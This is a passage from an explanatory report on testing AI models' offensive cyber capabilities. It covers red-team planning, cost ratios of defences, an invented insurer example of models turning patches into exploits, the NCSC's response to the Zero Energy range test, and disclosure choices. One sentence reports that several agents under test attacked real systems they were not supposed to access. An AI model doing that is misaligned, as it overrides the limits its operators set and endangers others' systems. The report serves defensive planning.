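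Rodriguez and colleagues would adjust such a plan for AI. Their example is APT42, an Iranian state-sponsored group that tricks its way into the networks and cloud accounts of NGOs, journalists, academics and activists. A red team would start from the group's usual techniques, then add capacity in the phases where AI saves the most work. For instance, it might send a tailored message to every employee, whereas the real group has so far had time for only a few.

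The red team can imitate the effects of AI by hand or use an actual agent. An agent gives better evidence of what AI can do, but several agents under test in 2026 attacked real systems they were not supposed to access. A company that runs an agent on its live network needs strict limits on what the agent can reach and someone ready to stop it.

The fourth use comes closest to measuring whether a defence works. Testers can calculate *C/p*, the average cost of a successful attack, with and without the defence. The ratio of the two is the factor by which the defence raises that cost.

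In ExploitGym, Claude Mythos Preview solved less than a third as many tasks with the usual software defences back on, and GPT-5.5 solved less than a fifth as many. If every run costs the same, a success on these tasks became about 3.5 times as expensive with Mythos Preview and 5.7 times with GPT-5.5. The true effect is probably smaller, because Wang and colleagues reran only tasks that the models had already solved, and a model may well fail the second time even without defences. A fair comparison would also rerun the tasks with the defences off.

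The two ratios also show that how much a defence hinders an attack depends on the model. The stronger model was hindered less, so a defence that looks excellent against last year's model may be much less effective against the next one.

### A worked illustration

The following example shows how a company could use a test result to make a decision. The company and all figures are invented, except the survey's rate of $2,000 for an expert's working day.

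An insurer lets its staff log in from home through a gateway that anyone on the internet can reach. Whenever the gateway's maker publishes a patch, attackers can study it and build an exploit to use against companies that haven't installed it yet. This work belongs to the weaponization phase of the seven-phase chain.

A tester gives a model one of these patches and an unpatched copy of the gateway. The gateway's normal defences are on and the model's safeguards are off. The model has no internet access and can spend up to $500 per run. It builds a working exploit in 14 of 20 runs. The 20 runs cost $5,800, or about $410 per exploit. An expert would need eight working days, at a cost of $16,000.

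For the insurer, the time an attacker saves matters more than the money. It has always installed patches within a week, which was fast enough when an expert needed eight working days to develop an exploit. The model's median successful run took 18 hours, so the gateway would be exposed for about six days.

An attacker can start 20 copies of the model at once and use the first exploit that works. The fastest run took seven hours, so even installing patches faster, say within 12 hours, would leave a gap of five hours. The insurer therefore also decides to restrict the gateway to company-owned devices until each patch is installed.

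The head of infrastructure owns the control and needs the authority to interrupt remote access during the working day. Without that authority, the 12-hour limit will probably fail the first time another department objects. People often worry that no one will be responsible for acting on findings. When the NCSC proposed that AI agents should search British systems for weaknesses, Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* whether anyone would fix what the agents found.

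For the retest, the insurer first records how long its next ten urgent patches take. Nine take 12 hours or less, and the tenth takes four days because a supplier runs the affected server. The tester then repeats the 20 runs with the same model, harness and budget against a patched gateway. Two runs succeed, both through a previously unknown flaw. The runs cost $9,600, or $4,800 per success, so timely patching makes a successful attack almost 12 times as expensive.

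The $4,800 figure is rough, because two successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1.2% to 32%, which would put the cost of a success between about $1,500 and $40,000. At $4,800, the attacker pays less than the $16,000 an expert would have cost before AI. The insurer also now has to report a previously unknown flaw to the gateway's maker and deal with a supplier who patches too slowly.

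### The response to Zero Energy

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to AISI's Zero Energy results on the day they came out, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by Peter Haigh. According to Help Net Security, Haigh told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as likely out of date. He also advised them to patch vulnerabilities within hours, monitor continuously for intruders, protect administrator accounts, and practise responding to attacks.

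KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) gives organisations three priorities, in order. The first is systems connected to the internet. Organisations should disconnect any that don't need to be online. For the rest, they should check whether they know what is exposed and maintain it fast enough, and whether they can detect suspicious activity on it, isolate it and recover it. The second priority is old systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor. Organisations should replace these or take them offline, and until then assume that someone may already have broken into them. The third is network-wide measures such as stronger logins and tested backups.

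According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new but said it had become more urgent. If the advice would have been the same without the test, though, it's fair to ask what five months of work on Zero Energy added.

The objection becomes stronger when the advice is set beside what happened in the test.

| Advice | Evidence from Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| Reduce internet exposure | None, because a router fault let the models reach internal services without breaking into the outer machines first |
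| Patch within hours | Little, because the machines lacked updates from September onwards and it is unclear how much this helped the models |
| Take old systems offline | None, because the network had no such systems |
| Protect administrator accounts | Mixed, because a dedicated administrators' workstation didn't stop the models, but Windows' protection for stored login secrets was off |
| Monitor and respond | Little, because automated protection didn't stop the models and no team was there to respond |

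The test therefore provided evidence about attackers but very little about which defences work against them. It also raises doubt about the advice, because the models took over the network even though AISI had followed many best practices when building it.

There are two reasonable replies to that doubt, though the second is untested. First, many real networks are worse protected than Zero Energy, and on those networks the advice would remove openings that even a much weaker attacker could use. Second, according to KBY Technologies, the NCSC thinks attacks like these would probably be detectable, so a team that responded in time might have stopped the models.

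The British authorities had been claiming for months that the matter was urgent. In an open letter in April, the UK government told business leaders to plan for AI capabilities to grow rapidly over the next year. It recommended the same steps as for traditional attacks, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. In June, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a joint statement by the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

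Unlike those forecasts, Zero Energy was an actual result. AISI's specialists had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, so even people who followed the subject closely had reason to change their minds. The result matters most to organisations that already have basic security in place and had assumed that only a skilled human team could take over a well-separated network. It changes little for a company that still uses default passwords, because ordinary criminals could already break in.

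Real attacks may also persuade people more than any test does. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The increase may partly reflect greater attention after a major attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, but a director who ignores a test on a simulated network may still notice when a government department's services go down.

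The cut-off date for old risk analyses is a crude way to express the urgency. An analysis from January 2026 would meet the cut-off, although no model had completed even The Last Ones by then. The NCSC's own 2025 assessment of AI and the cyber threat up to 2027 would be too old, although its main expectations still look right, namely that AI tools would spread to more attackers and that organisations which didn't keep up would become more vulnerable. It would be better to check an analysis's assumptions about attackers' skill, speed and costs than its date.

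Records of real incidents give defenders a reason to put internet-facing machines first. Zero Energy doesn't, because the models bypassed those machines by accident. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began with attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or attacks on remote services, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, which reports on the NCSC's annual review. At least two of these routes depend directly on what an organisation exposes to the internet.

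The most useful addition is probably an estimate of when comparable capabilities will be available for download. Haigh expects this during 2027, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months. At the four-to-six-month lag he cites, an open equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, would arrive between mid-March and mid-May. A company halfway through an 18-month project to replace an old server should therefore assume the server will face attacks using such models before the project ends, and isolate it now. The lag is based on earlier models and could change, but even a forecast that is wrong by six months is more useful for planning than a general call for urgency.

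AISI could make the next test more useful to defenders by changing one control at a time, which would show whether each control slows the models down. Twelve runs cost about $2,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run. Testing the network without any of five controls, and then with each one separately, would therefore cost perhaps $12,000 in model use. The staff time would cost more, but still much less than building a new range. AISI's planned version with stronger isolation would be a start.

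### Whether results have changed any defences

Test results have influenced what governments say and do. The ministers' April letter pointed to AISI as the source of an independent assessment of AI capabilities. In June, *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from the NCSC and the science and technology department (DSIT), described trials of leading models in the British government's own cyber defence. It cited AISI's evidence of rapid progress, but said that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use. The NCSC's Chichester says in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* that the government now finds vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find.

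Test results have also influenced developers' decisions. OpenAI restricted access to GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities after its own tests. Zero Energy's results had less influence. AISI said they supported the "Critical" rating for both Astra models, but OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch, Constantin reports.

It is harder to tell whether ordinary companies have changed anything, because an official warning isn't evidence that anyone installed a patch. KBY Technologies expects boards to start asking how long their companies take to patch internet-facing systems after a fix is released. If the NCSC collected that figure from a sample of organisations before and after a warning, it could find out whether the warning worked.

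Evidence from AI attackers facing active defenders is also limited. In the Alias Robotics experiments, attackers succeeded between 0% and 55% of the time against a defender that reacted automatically. An attacker with a 55% success rate would pay less than twice as much per success as one who never failed, but an attacker with a 0% rate would not succeed however much it spent. Defenders would need to know what explains this difference before they could rely on the approach.

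Exercises that pit human attackers against real staff can show how well an organisation responds to an attack. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes two assessments by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. At a government organisation, CISA's red team found a web application with default login details, sent phishing emails from an internal address and took over four workstations. Security software raised alerts, but the organisation struggled to act on them. A water organisation contained the first break-in quickly, but CISA found weaknesses in its account systems when testing resumed.

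The two organisations differed largely in what their staff did after an alert, which a range without people can't measure. If CISA repeated such an exercise with an AI agent as the attacker, it could test whether a competent team is still fast enough. It would still have to hide the timing from the staff, and it would have to limit the agent more tightly than it would a human red team.

### What to publish

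Testers who want to help defenders have to decide how much of each kind of detail to reveal, because attackers read the same reports.

Success rates, times, costs and test conditions seem safe to publish. Defenders can't plan without these figures, and anyone with access to a capable model can find out what it can do by trying it, though reading that taking over a network costs $168 might encourage a criminal. Faults in the test also seem safe to publish. AISI's account of the misconfigured router lets readers judge the Zero Energy result, and it doesn't help attackers because the network belongs to a fictional company.

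Reports of which control stopped a model, and at which phase, are somewhat riskier because someone building a better harness could use them as a list of problems to solve. But that person would run into the same controls anyway, and a company choosing between two products may have no other way to compare them. In most cases, the benefit to defenders probably outweighs the risk.

The exact steps of a successful attack are different, because a detailed write-up could give weaker models an ability they lack. GPT-4 did far better at exploiting known flaws when it had their published descriptions. A write-up could also spoil the test, since later models might learn the steps from their training data. Help Net Security's summary of the Zero Energy report describes the models' research only in broad terms. Testers can give the full records to the makers of the affected software and to agencies such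 as the NCSC, and turn what they learn into general advice for everyone else.

When testers withhold the details of an attack, outsiders can't check claims about it. Testers could reduce this problem by letting an independent expert read the records and publish a judgement without the details.

People who find a new flaw in real software usually tell the maker first and publish after a patch exists. AI weakens this protection because it can use what the patch reveals to build an exploit. In ExploitBench, the best models turned many patches into full exploits. Once a patch is released, organisations therefore need to install it before attackers can exploit the flaw. Testers and makers can help by agreeing on the release date in advance, warning operators of critical systems that an urgent patch is coming, and withholding technical details until most users have had time to install it.
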